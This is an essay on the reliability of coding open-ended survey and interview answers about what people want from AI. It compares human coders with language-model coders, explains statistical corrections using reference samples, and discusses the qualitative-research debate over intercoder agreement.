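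In *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) asked trained coders to recode sample manifestos and compared the results with the manifesto project's master coding. This let them estimate, for each category, how often coders classified its statements correctly and which categories they chose when they didn't. They concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem" and recommended a much simpler set of categories.

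Benoit, one of the three, gives figures from recoding tests of this kind in his lecture slides, *Day 3* (2011). In one comparison, the master coding gave a text a left–right score of 25.2, clearly on the right, while the test coders' median score was 5.96, close to the centre. A median isn't affected much by one or two careless coders, and this one means that at least half the test coders placed the text far to the left of the master coding.

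A passage from a New Zealand manifesto in the same slides shows how this can happen. In the master coding, the party's description of people without jobs as a waste of productive effort is under productivity, and its support for full employment is under economic goals. Its support for "the dignity of labour" and its refusal to accept unemployment as a tool of economic management are both under support for labour groups. A coder could reasonably have chosen labour groups for all four statements, which would make a conservative party look more left-wing. More generally, when coders put statements in the wrong categories at random, a party with a strong position loses more statements from its own side than it gains, so its score moves toward the centre.

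McDonald and Budge, however, argue in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)* that the project's data have proved robust and valid in a wide range of research, though they accept that all such estimates contain some error. Both views can be right, because errors that make a single manifesto's score unreliable may matter less in an average over hundreds. When a study of what people want from AI reports one percentage for one code and someone acts on it, that percentage is more like a single manifesto's score.

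The project tested its coders during training by correlating their category percentages with those in the master coding. This is a sensible check on totals, but a coder can match them while putting many statements in the wrong categories, if the errors cancel out. Those errors may not cancel out in a text with a different mix of statements.

### Correcting a percentage with a reference sample

Researchers who know the sensitivity and specificity of their coding can use the formula above to correct a percentage. In practice they have to estimate both, and estimates from another study may not apply to the answers they are coding. A more direct method is to draw a random sample of the answers, have people code it carefully, and measure how far off the model's percentage is. Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning are recent statistical methods built on this idea.

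Suppose a language model codes every answer and finds that 30% of people want fewer refusals. Researchers then draw a random reference sample, in which people give the code to 24% of answers and the model gives it to 31%. The model is seven points too high in the sample, so it is probably about seven points too high overall:

corrected share = 30% − (31% − 24%) = 23%

The model found a slightly higher share of these requests in the sample (31%) than in the full set (30%), which suggests that the sample happened to contain a few too many. The correction adjusts for that, whereas reporting the 24% without using the model would not.

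The gain in precision can be worthwhile. Suppose people code a sample of 500 answers, and the model wrongly adds the code to 9% of them and misses it in 2%. The 24% from human coding alone has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, while the corrected 23% has a margin of about 2.8 points if the full dataset is very large. People would have to code about 870 answers to get that precision without the model. With these error rates, the earlier formula gives nearly the same percentage, 22.7%.

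Adding a poor model's codes can make an estimate less precise than using people's codes alone. In the existential risk example, where the model's codes give 6.7% and the true figure is 2.3%, an estimate corrected with people's codes for 500 answers would have a margin of error of about 2.0 points, compared with 1.3 points for an estimate from those 500 answers alone. The margin is wider because the model's many false positives add more noise than information. Newer versions of these methods give the model's codes less weight when they add little information.

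Design-based supervised learning applies the correction to each answer, so researchers can also use it in regressions. Each answer's value starts as the model's code, 1 or 0. For answers in the reference sample, researchers subtract the model's code from the person's, divide the result by the answer's probability of selection, and add that to the starting value. If each answer had a 1 in 100 chance of selection and the person said no where the model said yes, the value becomes 1 − 100, or −99. A single value like this isn't meaningful, but estimates from averages and regressions that use these values are correct on average. Researchers can also give answers that mention extinction a higher chance of selection, which helps with rare codes, provided they know the chance for every answer.

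To compare groups, researchers need a reference sample from each group. In the two regions where 15% of people worried about surveillance, the model's coding gave figures of 16.3% and 20.5%. With a separate sample from each region, researchers would find errors of 1.3 and 5.5 points, and correcting for them would bring both figures close to 15%. With a single pooled sample, they would find an average error of about 3.4 points, and subtracting it from both figures would leave the false gap of 4.2 points unchanged.

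This takes a lot of hand coding. If 500 answers from each region were hand-coded, with the error rates from the refusals example, the difference between two regions would have a margin of error of about 4 points. That would be enough to confirm a gap like the one for surveillance, but not the small gaps for cognitive atrophy and loss of meaning. Covering all twelve of Anthropic's regions would mean hand-coding 6,000 interviews.

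The correction works even if the model is inaccurate, whatever pattern its errors follow, but it depends on how researchers draw and code the sample. They have to draw it at random from the answers they are reporting on. If people code only the English interviews, for example, the correction applies only to those. Researchers also have to settle the model's prompt before they use the sample. If they keep adjusting the prompt until the model matches these 500 answers, the model will look more accurate there than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. The people coding shouldn't see the model's codes, or they may copy its mistakes.

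### When the people are wrong too

These methods assume that the human coders are correct. If they aren't, the corrected figure estimates the share they would have reported, mistakes included, if they had coded everything. Suppose the people who coded refusals had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The corrected 23% would then correspond to a true share of about 19%, and its margin of error would not account for the coders' mistakes.

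When coders disagree, the result depends on which coder the researchers choose as the standard. In the earlier example, one coder put truthfulness at 49% and the other at 27%, and correcting a model against either coder would roughly reproduce that coder's figure. Researchers can at least report both figures, or have the coders discuss the answers they disagree on before using their codes as a reference.

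Mistakes that human coders and the model share are worse, because the correction can't detect them. If both count requests for brevity as requests for truth, their codes don't differ, so the reported percentage of requests for truth stays too high.

Grimmer and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead of choosing one coder's result. They assume that both coders are right when they agree and that one of them is right when they disagree. In the earlier worked example, both coders said yes to "wants truthfulness" for 380 of 1,000 answers and disagreed on 220, so under this assumption the true share is between 38% and 60%. For "wants privacy", both said yes for 20 answers and disagreed on 60, so the true share is between 2% and 8%.

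They narrow such ranges by also assuming that each coder's accuracy is the same in every category. In their example, where the true figure was 70% and the coders averaged 64%, this gives a range of about 70% to 76%. This assumption is doubtful for rare codes, since most coders find it much easier to see that an answer has nothing to do with privacy than to decide whether a vague remark about "my data" counts. Without it, if two coders each report 5% for privacy, we can conclude only that the true figure is probably between 2% and 8%, and even that requires the coders to be right whenever they agree.

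## What happens when a language model does the coding

In many recent studies of what people want from AI, a language model does some or all of the coding, often because there are too many answers for people to read. Researchers use models to write the codebook, apply it to the answers, and choose quotations to publish. Each task needs its own check, because a model that applies a codebook accurately may still write a poor one, and a badly chosen quotation can misrepresent answers that the model coded correctly.

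### Writing the codebook

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale first tried having a model inductively code the PRISM answers by itself. They showed it the answers one after another and gave it tools for keeping its own codebook. The first codes were useful and coherent, but as the answers accumulated, the codes became too broad or redundant, and the model rarely corrected them. The researchers gave up on this approach and adapted the ValueCompass list.

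Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest the failure is linked to "model collapse", the deterioration of models trained on their own output. The comparison is loose, because nobody was training the model here. The order in which the model works may be enough to explain the failure. It can easily add a code for the current answer, but it has to go back over earlier answers to find that two old codes mean the same thing. Human teams schedule rounds of review for this purpose. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also note that other researchers had more success when people supervised the model closely or combined it with other methods, such as grouping answers by similarity of meaning.

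A model's codebook can also be too coarse. Langer Research's *A Pilot Test of AI Coding of Open-Ended Survey Responses* describes a summer 2025 trial in which the polling firm asked Claude Opus 4 to code answers from 1,166 Texans about what was going well in their local public schools. The firm's analysts had sorted the answers into 45 categories, and the model created 21. It filed remarks about parents under "community involvement", so its results didn't show that some people had praised parents specifically. It also split one idea into two categories, caring teachers and good teachers. The analysts found only one category in the model's list that theirs lacked, special education, and it covered three answers.

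In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) used several models and much more human review. They asked 860 Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to help with their work and where they didn't. Three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, separately read the answers and proposed themes, listing the respondents who supported each one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then merged the three lists. A theme found by only one model needed support from at least three respondents to stay in. Two researchers read every remaining theme alongside the answers cited for it, wrote examples of what did and didn't belong, and split, merged, added and removed themes until they agreed.

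This procedure is good at catching themes that the answers don't support. It is weaker at finding wishes that all three models missed, because the researchers reviewed the answers the models had cited. They could add missing themes, but they would have to read the other answers to know what was missing. People also tend to anchor on suggestions from an AI, so a ready-made list probably affects what reviewers notice. Researchers can reduce this risk by drafting some codes of their own before they see the model's, as the main PRISM coder did.

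### Models that agree with each other

Once the developer study had its codebook, all three models coded every answer, and a theme counted if at least two models assigned it. Krippendorff's alpha among the models ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the themes, with a mean of 0.94. That is higher than the agreement between people in the other studies of attitudes to AI, but it measures only agreement among the models. Two researchers spot-checked the models' coding, but Choudhuri and colleagues give no agreement figure for this check in their account of the method.

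Agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each misread 10% of answers, for a code that truly applies to half of them. If their mistakes are independent, any two models agree on 82% of answers, and alpha is about 0.64. A majority vote is wrong for only 2.8% of answers, because at least two models must misread the same answer. If all three instead misread the same 10%, for example by taking requests for brevity as requests for truth, they agree on every answer and alpha is 1, but the majority vote is wrong for 10%.

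For a code like this, an alpha of 0.94 could come from three models that each make independent mistakes on about 1.5% of answers, or from much less accurate models that share most of their mistakes. Researchers can tell which only by comparing the models' codes with careful human coding.

Choudhuri and colleagues chose models from three companies because models from the same company are more likely to share errors. This was sensible, but all three models still used the same codebook and had learned from much of the same public text. They can also make the same mistake when an answer is incomplete. One developer, asked where AI should help with documentation, mentoring and similar work, wrote "Everything", but when asked what AI should not handle, wrote "Communicating with coworkers". The researchers had the models read both answers together. If the models had read only the first, all three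 would probably have agreed, wrongly, that the developer wanted help with all of this work.

In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had two AI coders label material from four earlier datasets: learning dialogues, human rights cases, interview answers and medical abstracts. The coders' agreement with each other was above 0.85 for all 20 labels, but their accuracy, measured against the existing labels, averaged 0.68 and fell as low as 0.31 for one label.

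The accuracy figure is an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of a coder's yes answers that are correct. A perfect coder scores 1. If true cases and non-cases are equally common, a coder who answers yes every time scores 0.67. Kim and Mitchell balanced their data before scoring, so an average of 0.68 may be hardly better than answering yes every time without reading the text.

Both coders were GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current models. The results still show that two coders can agree without being accurate. These two were copies of the same model, run at the setting that makes its output least random, so comparing them was close to asking the same coder twice. Their disagreements were more informative, because accuracy averaged only 0.60 where the two differed or one couldn't decide. Researchers with limited time could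 have people check those answers first, as long as they also check a random sample of the answers on which the models agree.

### How Pew tuned and scored its prompt

Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* gives a full procedure for coding with a model, including the prompt. Pew, an American research organisation, wanted to know how many people in an online poll were giving genuine answers. In November 2024 it asked 11,114 adults what they would like politicians in Washington to know about their situation. The codebook separated relevant answers from refusals, gibberish, product reviews such as "Excellent quality", other non sequiturs, and text that an AI had probably written.

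Pew first had two people independently code the same 300 answers, and they reached an alpha of 0.85. It then had another 900 coded, for a reference sample of 1,200. Its researchers wrote a prompt for GPT-4o, ran it on the reference sample, read the answers where the model and the people differed, and revised the prompt to correct systematic problems. They repeated this several times. With the final prompt, GPT-4o matched the human codes for 89% of answers and had an F1 score of 0.86. The researchers then used that prompt to code the remaining 9,900 or so answers.

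Pew therefore tuned and scored the prompt on the same answers, and its description of the method doesn't mention a separate set held back for a final test. The prompt is probably less accurate on the rest, though perhaps not by much, because a few pages of instructions can't be fitted to the quirks of 1,200 answers. The prompt also contains about 40 examples, each under its correct category. Pew doesn't say where it got them, and the drop in accuracy would be larger if they came from the reference sample.

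Pew could have avoided this problem without any more human coding by revising the prompt on 600 of the answers and scoring it once on the other 600. The margin of error for the 89% would have risen only from 1.8 points to about 2.5.

The 89% also doesn't measure whether GPT-4o can tell a sincere answer from one pasted in from ChatGPT, which is one of the hardest judgments. Pew added the category for AI-written text after people had coded the reference sample, in which such answers counted as relevant. When it scored the model, it treated AI-written and relevant answers as one category. Pew also drew the sample to include enough careless respondents, who had failed trap questions elsewhere in the survey. The full survey had a different mix of answers, so the model's accuracy on it could differ from 89%.

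Most of Pew's categories are much easier to apply than a list of human values. Almost anyone can see that "Pizza" doesn't answer a question about laws, and Pew's two coders agreed far more closely than the two who coded the PRISM answers. A model that passes Pew's test might still fail to distinguish Prudent from Interpretability.

### A polling firm's poor results

In its second test, Langer Research gave Claude Opus 4 the analysts' 45 categories and asked it to code the school answers again. For 823 of the 1,166 answers (71%), at least one code differed from the analysts'. The model made some bizarre errors, such as filing "sports" under food and nourishment, and "access to meals" under sports. It also coded "I think Texas public schools are declining" as a positive attitude to public education.

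Several of these errors are ones a keyword search would make. In the first test, the model put "I have no children in the system" under "STEM/technology", and "system" contains the letters "stem". It filed "Parents seem to care" under teachers' care and dedication, and it left "There is no violence" without any code. Langer Research used the web version of Claude and asked for the results as a single spreadsheet, so the model may have written a short program to match words instead of reading each answer. The confusion of sports with food looks more like a slip between columns. If these guesses are right, the test results reflect how the firm set up the task more than how well the model could understand English.

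The firm also gave the model only the category names, although its human coders work from a codebook that describes each category. It acknowledges that descriptions and examples might have helped, and that the test had several other limits, such as using only one model and one complicated question.

The 71% is a strict measure, because one wrong code out of 45 makes the whole answer count as a mismatch. Suppose each mismatched answer had two wrong decisions on average, one code missing and one extra. The model would then have agreed with the analysts on 97% of the 52,470 yes-or-no decisions. But a model that left the entire spreadsheet blank would also have scored about 97%, since the analysts gave each answer only 1.2 codes on average. To judge whether the model would have changed the poll's findings, readers need the percentage in each category under both codings, which the firm doesn't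 report.

Langer Research sells surveys with careful human coding, so it has an interest in finding that a model codes badly, just as Anthropic has an interest in finding that Claude codes well. But Langer published its prompts and many of the errors, so readers can judge for themselves what went wrong. Its conference notes from May 2025 also include results from other firms. Samantha Collins of ICF found that a model's codes matched human coding in 76% of cases, and Jake Nelson of the Harris Poll found 75%.

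Results published in 2026 look better, though the tests are small. In the robot study and the study of socially intelligent AI, the models agreed with people nearly as well as the people agreed with each other. The developer study used three even newer models, but the researchers didn't score them against people. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may well read short answers more accurately than the models tested. A researcher who uses one of them still needs a reference sample for the question being studied.

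### How the prompt and the model change the result

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale print two prompts in their appendices and say they used the first. The prompts differ in ways that would change the counts.

| | Prompt used | Other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Influential | Whether the AI should stay neutral or take a position and try to influence users | "influence and inspire others" |
| Social Order | Following and enforcing norms, moderation practices and guardrails | "protect social order" |
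| If the answer doesn't mention a value | "Not present" | "Not present" in one place, "mixed or unclear" in another |
| Ambition, in the worked example | Rejected | Not present |

Under the second prompt, a complaint about censorship would not obviously count as a comment on "social order", so the finding that guardrails divide people might have disappeared. The contradictory rule about unmentioned values could have distorted the results more. The researchers count every "mixed" code as a mention, so a model that followed the rule literally would have recorded each respondent as having mixed feelings about dozens of values.

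The prompt is also ambiguous, because its definition of Influential covers both neutrality and influence without stating which counts as "desired". The human coder counted wishes for neutrality as rejections, but a model could reasonably have marked them as desired. The two would then have disagreed about many answers without either misreading them.

The prompt's worked example also supports its code for ambition with a sentence that isn't in the sample answer. A human coder would probably dismiss this as a slip, but models tend to imitate the examples they are given, so a model might also invent evidence for its codes. The prompt also requires a quotation or summary to support every code, which makes the coding easier to check, but only if the quoted words are real. Researchers can test this automatically by searching each answer for the words the model quotes from it.

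The prompt covered all 51 codes at once, for a batch of answers. Kim and Mitchell had their models consider one code at a time to reduce ambiguity, and found that accuracy was higher when the codebook text and the excerpt were short. This may be partly because simple ideas take fewer words to define, although Kim and Mitchell tried to account for that. Running 51 separate prompts on every answer costs more, but researchers could at least use separate prompts for the codes they plan to put in a headline.

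Models also tend to assign more codes than people do. In the PRISM study, the model gave systematically higher counts than the human coder, although both codings shared nine of their ten most common values. At Langer Research, excluding answers the model didn't code, the model assigned 1.5 codes per answer and the analysts assigned 1.2. If the extra codes are false positives, a model's ranking of the most common wishes is likely to be more trustworthy than its percentage for a rare wish.

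In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann and colleagues measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models, and used the results to test 2,361 hypotheses. With the most capable models, about one hypothesis in three led to a wrong conclusion, such as finding a difference between groups that didn't exist or missing one that did. With small models, about half did. The risk was greatest for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, and several of the regional differences in the PRISM answers are close to it. Baumann and colleagues also found that trying a few models and a few wordings of the prompt was enough to make almost any result look significant. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the model and prompt in advance, or by reporting the results from every version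 they tried.

A model's errors can also depend on who is speaking. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023), Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao compared models' coding with human coding of interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The models' mistakes were related to the characteristics of the people interviewed, and errors of this kind create false differences between groups. Simpler classifiers that they trained on good human coding were more accurate and less biased. Newer models than those of 2023 may do better with such interviews, but accuracy on American survey answers doesn't show that a model codes everyone's interviews or answers equally well.

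The same prompt may produce different codes when it is run again. At the May 2025 conference, Masahiko Aida of the firm Applecart reported that different models coded the same answers in notably different ways, and that a single tool gave different results at two different times. Companies often update their models, so researchers who want others to be able to check their work need to record the exact version and keep its output.

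### When Claude codes interviews that Claude conducted

Claude both conducted and coded the 81,000 interviews with Claude users, which makes errors common to both steps harder to detect. If Claude misunderstands a reply and bases its next question on the misunderstanding, a classifier built on the same model may misread the transcript in the same way. A person, or a model from another company, would be more likely to notice the mistake.

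The results don't suggest that Claude overlooked criticism of Claude. Unreliability was the most common concern, 11.7% of people complained that AI is too restricted, and 10.8% that it is too agreeable. Claude may be more likely to overstate problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which advises outside researchers on interpreting Claude's descriptions of ordinary chats, warns that Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor, and may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". If Claude did the same when coding the interviews, the average of 2.3 concerns per person is too high.

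The same guidance warns against forcing Claude to give an answer. If researchers ask what is wrong with each conversation and don't let Claude answer "nothing", it will find something wrong with all of them. Anthropic gives the example of asking about users' attitudes to running. Claude might infer that someone who asked for book recommendations prefers to sit still, and conclude that they dislike running.

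The interview study allowed for people with nothing to report. About 11% had no concerns, and 1% expressed no wish. But the classification of wishes seems to have had no "other" category, because the nine published categories add up to 98.9% and the 1% without a wish accounts for the rest. Every wish, from people in 159 countries, apparently went into one of those nine categories. By contrast, even the rebuilt list in the job experiments of the 1970s missed much of what people said unprompted. Anthropic's categories are much broader, which explains part of the difference. "Personal transformation", for example, includes therapy, physical health and romance with an AI. The rest of the difference may come from answers that fitted no category well but went into the nearest one.

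Anthropic's main article gives no figures for how often people agreed with Claude's labels. It refers readers to an appendix for its methods and limitations, but several searches did not find that appendix.

Anthropic has published validation figures for other classifiers, including those in a study of emotional conversations. Its researchers tested their definitions and prompts on WildChat, a public collection of chats, and revised them until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. Three people then practised on 11 conversations that users had agreed to share, and labelled 100 independently. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that Claude's labels matched theirs 84.3% of the time for the type of conversation, 89.8% for whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and 93.9% for whether the user mainly wanted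 a piece of content written.

This is a better test than Pew's in one respect, because the researchers tuned the prompts on different conversations from the ones they used for scoring. But they didn't correct the figures for chance. If Claude had pushed back in half of the conversations, 89.8% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.80. If it had pushed back in only one in ten, kappa would be about 0.43, and a classifier that always answered "no" would have done just as well on percent agreement. With 100 conversations, the 84.3% figure has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The conversations also came from people who had sent feedback or reported bugs, and they may not be typical.

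The 2025 figures come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and concern what happened in a chat, so they aren't evidence of how well a different classifier identifies what someone most wants from AI. *Clio Privacy Preserving Insights into Real World AI Use* reports 94% accuracy for the tool Anthropic uses to analyse chats, but that figure has the same limit because it measures how closely the tool recovered the mix of topics in a synthetic dataset. Anthropic cautions that its published accuracy figures for the tool cover only topics, and warns against citing them to support judgments about users' emotions or Claude's behaviour. During the same project, it withheld an entire set of results from researchers at Oxford because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made the results misleading.

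In its economic analysis of the interviews, Anthropic asked Claude to infer facts the interviewer never asked about, such as a person's occupation and career stage, and it warns that these inferences could be wrong. Anthropic let Claude leave gaps when the answer was unclear. Claude assigned a career stage to only about half of the participants, and 42% gave no clear indication of whether AI had made them more productive. Leaving gaps is better than forcing a guess, but the gaps aren't random. Early-career workers were much more likely than senior ones to see a threat to their jobs. Someone who fears for their job because they are junior has a reason to mention it, while a contented junior may never bring it up, so part of the difference could come from who gave Claude enough information to classify them. Anthropic could check by asking people directly how long they had been working.

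### Choosing the quotations

Readers use quotations to judge whether a category means what its name suggests. Anthropic used Claude to find "representative quotes" in the interviews, and its staff then reviewed those quotes to remove identifying details. The clearest or most moving quotation in a category is rarely a typical one. If one model both assigns the codes and chooses the examples, it will tend to pick answers that fit its interpretation of the code, so the quotations are unlikely to reveal errors in that interpretation.

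Anthropic defines its "misinformation" concern in terms of deepfakes, propaganda and the erosion of shared reality. The main quotation under that heading is from an American who complains that an assistant which "sounds sure but is often wrong" creates a permanent "fact-check tax". That complaint fits a separate category, unreliability, whose definition includes the burden of checking AI's work. The person may have talked about propaganda elsewhere in the interview, and people could receive both labels. But if Claude often coded complaints about wrong answers as fear of misinformation, the 13.6% reported for that concern is too high.

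The quotations about people's hopes have a similar problem. Six of the nine describe something that has already happened, such as a software engineer in Mexico now leaving work in time to pick up their children. These six are good evidence that AI has helped some people, but when used to illustrate hopes, they make those hopes look more thoroughly tested by experience than the percentages can show.

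Choudhuri and colleagues reduced this risk at the codebook stage by checking each theme against all the answers cited for it, including some that looked similar but didn't belong. Few published reports let readers make the same check. A researcher could print five randomly chosen answers from each category beside the most vivid one, and add a borderline case with the reason for including it. Any random answer that identifies the speaker would have to be replaced. Answers that don't fit the label should be counted, because their share of the random sample is a rough estimate of how often the model is wrong when it assigns that label.

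Models can also alter or invent quotations. Researchers can catch most of these errors by checking that the exact words appear in the transcript. This is harder when the interviews are in 70 languages, because many of the published English quotations are presumably translations. Someone who reads the original language has to check those translations against the transcript, and can also judge whether the person was expressing the wish the quotation is meant to illustrate.

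## Whether disagreement between coders is error or information

Two careful coders can disagree about whether the carer's "straight answers" means accurate ones or blunt ones. If one coder has made a mistake, or the codebook has a gap, researchers should correct it before counting the answers. If her answer supports both readings, a single percentage leaves out that ambiguity.

### Braun and Clarke's argument

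The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed reflexive thematic analysis, probably the best-known interpretive method. The analyst reads the material closely, labels passages and gradually builds the labels into a few themes. A theme is an idea that connects what people said, such as "help isn't help if I have to check it", rather than a topic such as "benefits of AI". The analyst uses no fixed codebook and changes the labels as their understanding develops.

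Braun and Clarke explain why they don't measure agreement in the University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis*. Their argument has four steps:

- Meaning doesn't lie in the text waiting for someone to find it. Analysts create it by bringing their own knowledge and history to what people said.
- No single coding is therefore the accurate one. Coding can be superficial or insightful, but it can't be right or wrong.
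- Agreement between two coders can't show that they are accurate. It shows that they have learned to code in the same way.
- Aiming for agreement tends to make the analysis worse, because codes that several people can apply identically are often superficial.

Braun and Clarke, in *One size fits all?*, praise a study of foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong as an example of the method. One of the researchers had employed such workers himself and drew on that experience when considering what the participants had left unsaid. A coder following a rulebook would have had to set that experience aside. Braun and Clarke call attempts to demonstrate reliability in this kind of work "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless".

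A text can support several readings without supporting every reading, so coding can still be wrong. If a respondent writes "Don't make things up" and a coder marks "wants privacy", the coder is wrong. Braun and Clarke seem to accept this in practice, because their checklist for a good analysis includes checking whether the quoted extracts support the analyst's claims.

Training can produce agreement between coders, but it isn't the only possible cause. If two strangers who have only read the codebook both mark "Don't make things up" as a request for truth, the simplest explanation is that the respondent asked for truth.

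### What a published percentage assumes

Content analysts such as Krippendorff reply that researchers who publish a percentage have already assumed that someone else could repeat the coding. "49% of respondents asked for truthfulness" is a claim about the respondents. If another careful reader would have reported 27%, the figure depends partly on who did the coding, and a developer can't use it to learn how many people asked for truthfulness.

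Some qualitative researchers take a similar view but don't want agreement scores everywhere. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, found such scores in only about one in nine qualitative papers on human–computer interaction. They think the scores make more sense when the codes are the result than when the codes are a step toward a theme. O'Connor and Joffe (2020), in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*, add that comparing codes can help a team examine its assumptions, which interpretive researchers also want.

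Braun and Clarke are less opposed to reliability checks than their strongest statements suggest. They suggest that a codebook or a reliability check might have suited one study, which sorted mental health patients' experiences of progress questionnaires into helpful and unhelpful aspects, better than their own method. They also limit the standards in *Reporting guidelines for qualitative research* (Braun and Clarke, 2024) to research that shares their interpretive values. They mainly object to researchers who claim to use the reflexive method and then report a kappa, or to reviewers who demand one.

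The two sides are therefore mostly judging different claims, and a single paper can contain both kinds. The PRISM paper does.

| Claim about the PRISM answers | If a second careful reader disagrees |
|---|---|
| 49% of respondents asked for truthfulness | The figure may depend on who did the coding |
| People with graduate degrees asked for it more often | The gap may depend on how the coder read their wording |
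| People who ask for truth can mean incompatible things | The claim stands if the quotations show it |
| The insistence on facts may reflect frustration with chatbots | Readers have two interpretations to compare |

Interpretive studies can also contain claims that a second reader should be able to reproduce. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser and reported four themes about their beliefs. They gave no agreement scores because, they write, these "suggest a single truth exists in the data". That is reasonable for the themes, but they also report that almost every participant had their own strategy for writing prompts and that no strategy dominated. Those are rough counts, which a second reader could check without scoring the rest of the analysis.

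Braun and Clarke also object to percentages because nobody can tell what it means when a participant doesn't mention something, a problem that remains even if coders agree perfectly. Their objection is about interviews, where some people never discuss a given subject, so it is weaker for PRISM, where everyone answered the same question. It applies most to the figures taken from Anthropic's whole interviews, such as the 33% who talked about learning.

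### Was the disagreement over PRISM inherent?

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale write that their moderate agreement scores "reflect the inherent subjectivity of value annotation". Better rules would not help much if subjectivity were the only cause, but the researchers also point to "divergent but stable interpretations" of particular codes, notably Helpful Friendship Love and Customisation, and expect joint work on the codebook to help.

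These explanations are hard to reconcile. If one coder always files "be helpful" under Helpful Friendship Love and the other under Utility, they are following different rules, and one more sentence in the codebook could specify which to use.

However, the two codes the paper names can't account for most of the disagreement. Together they make up about 12% of the mentions the first coder recorded. If the overall kappa of 0.49 weights each code by how often she used it, and the coders did no better than chance on these two, their average kappa on the other codes would still be only 0.56. Either many other codes had the same problem, the answers were hard to code, or the two coders interpreted them differently, and the published figures can't show which.

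### Finding out why coders disagree

Each of these causes calls for a different response. If the rule is vague, researchers should rewrite it. If the answer is ambiguous, as "straight answers" is, they should record it as ambiguous. Sometimes neither is at fault, and readers understand the same plain words differently. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite the Global AI Dialogues study, in which people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan all wanted AI in education to be accessible. The Nigerian participants took this to mean the quality of the output, while the German and Japanese participants took it to mean personalisation. Coders from those countries might differ in the same way over a request for "accessible AI" without noticing any ambiguity. In that case, researchers should report both readings.

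One way to tell these causes apart is to have each person recode some answers a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier codes. Suppose each coder repeats 96% of their own decisions on a code, but the two agree on only 78%. Occasional slips would make them disagree on about 4% of answers, so most of the 22% comes from a consistent difference between them. If each coder repeated only about 78% of their own decisions, both would be guessing because the rule or the answers were unclear.

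Researchers should also check where coders disagree. If coders keep disagreeing over the same two codes, the definitions probably overlap. If most disagreements are about a few answers, regardless of the code, those answers are probably unclear. This is another reason to publish agreement for each code.

Discussing the disputed answers helps too, if each coder writes down a reason before they talk. Otherwise the junior coder may give way. Some disputes will turn out to be oversights, and others will come from gaps in the codebook. A few will remain after both coders understand each other, and those are the most likely to be real differences in interpretation.

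Agreement nearly always rises after such a discussion, and Braun and Clarke would say that the coders have only trained each other. Researchers can test this by giving the revised codebook and fresh answers to two people who weren't part of the discussion. If they agree more than another pair using the old codebook, the old rule was vague. If only the original pair improves, Braun and Clarke's explanation is probably right.

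### Keeping the disagreement in the data

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argue in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that people who build AI datasets should keep disagreement between labelers instead of removing it. They had many people label the same medical sentences, for example by marking whether a sentence said that a drug treats a disease, and used the spread of labels to judge both the sentences and the label categories. Disagreement over one sentence may mean that it is unclear, while confusion between the same two labels across many sentences probably means that the labels overlap. They also warn that very detailed instructions can produce agreement by hiding real ambiguity.

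For the carer's answer, this would mean asking ten people and recording that six of them saw a request for truth, instead of entering a 1 or a 0. Recording the split matters when researchers add up the answers. Suppose the average for a code is 50%. All ten coders may have given the code to the same half of the respondents, or they may have split five to five on every answer. The published percentage would be the same, but the researchers would have found a group of people who want something only in the first case.

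The method has two weaknesses. If the codebook is poor, the spread of codes mostly reflects its flaws. And a coder who disagrees with everyone about everything is often not paying attention, but may instead disagree because of a different background, for example as the only Nigerian in a group of ten. Researchers can check attention separately by including some answers that nobody could reasonably misread.

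Having ten people code the 150 PRISM answers that already have two human coders would take only about as much work as having one person code all 1,500. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale have good reason to try it. Citing Aroyo and Welty, they argue that people's values are contextual and unstable, and they criticise AI developers for averaging conflicting preferences into one signal. But their own table of percentages is based on one person's reading of each answer.

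### Whether a machine can interpret

Some researchers think it is wrong in principle to have a language model do the coding, however well it agrees with people. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025) responds to an open letter by Jowsey, Braun, Clarke and two colleagues, which more than 400 scholars signed. The letter rejects generative AI for reflexive analysis at every stage, including initial coding. Jowsey and colleagues argue that a model predicts words without understanding them, and that only a person can reflect on how their own position shapes a reading. De Paoli notes that they also go beyond reflexive work, stating that qualitative research in general should remain "a distinctly human practice".

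De Paoli's reply follows Alan Turing, who replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether their answers could pass for a person's. De Paoli argues that we can't observe understanding directly in other people either, so researchers should ask whether a person working with a model can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. He also repeated one of the tests in which Jowsey and other colleagues had found that Copilot invented quotations. When he gave GPT-4o one interview at a time and separated the steps, the quotations were real and the themes partly matched the original study's.

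He judged the match himself, mainly from the names of the themes, and says that more rigorous comparisons are possible. For example, he paired the original theme "lack of insight" with the model's "professional support challenges", a match another reader might well reject. His evidence for machine analysis therefore depends partly on human coding, and he doesn't report that anyone else checked it.

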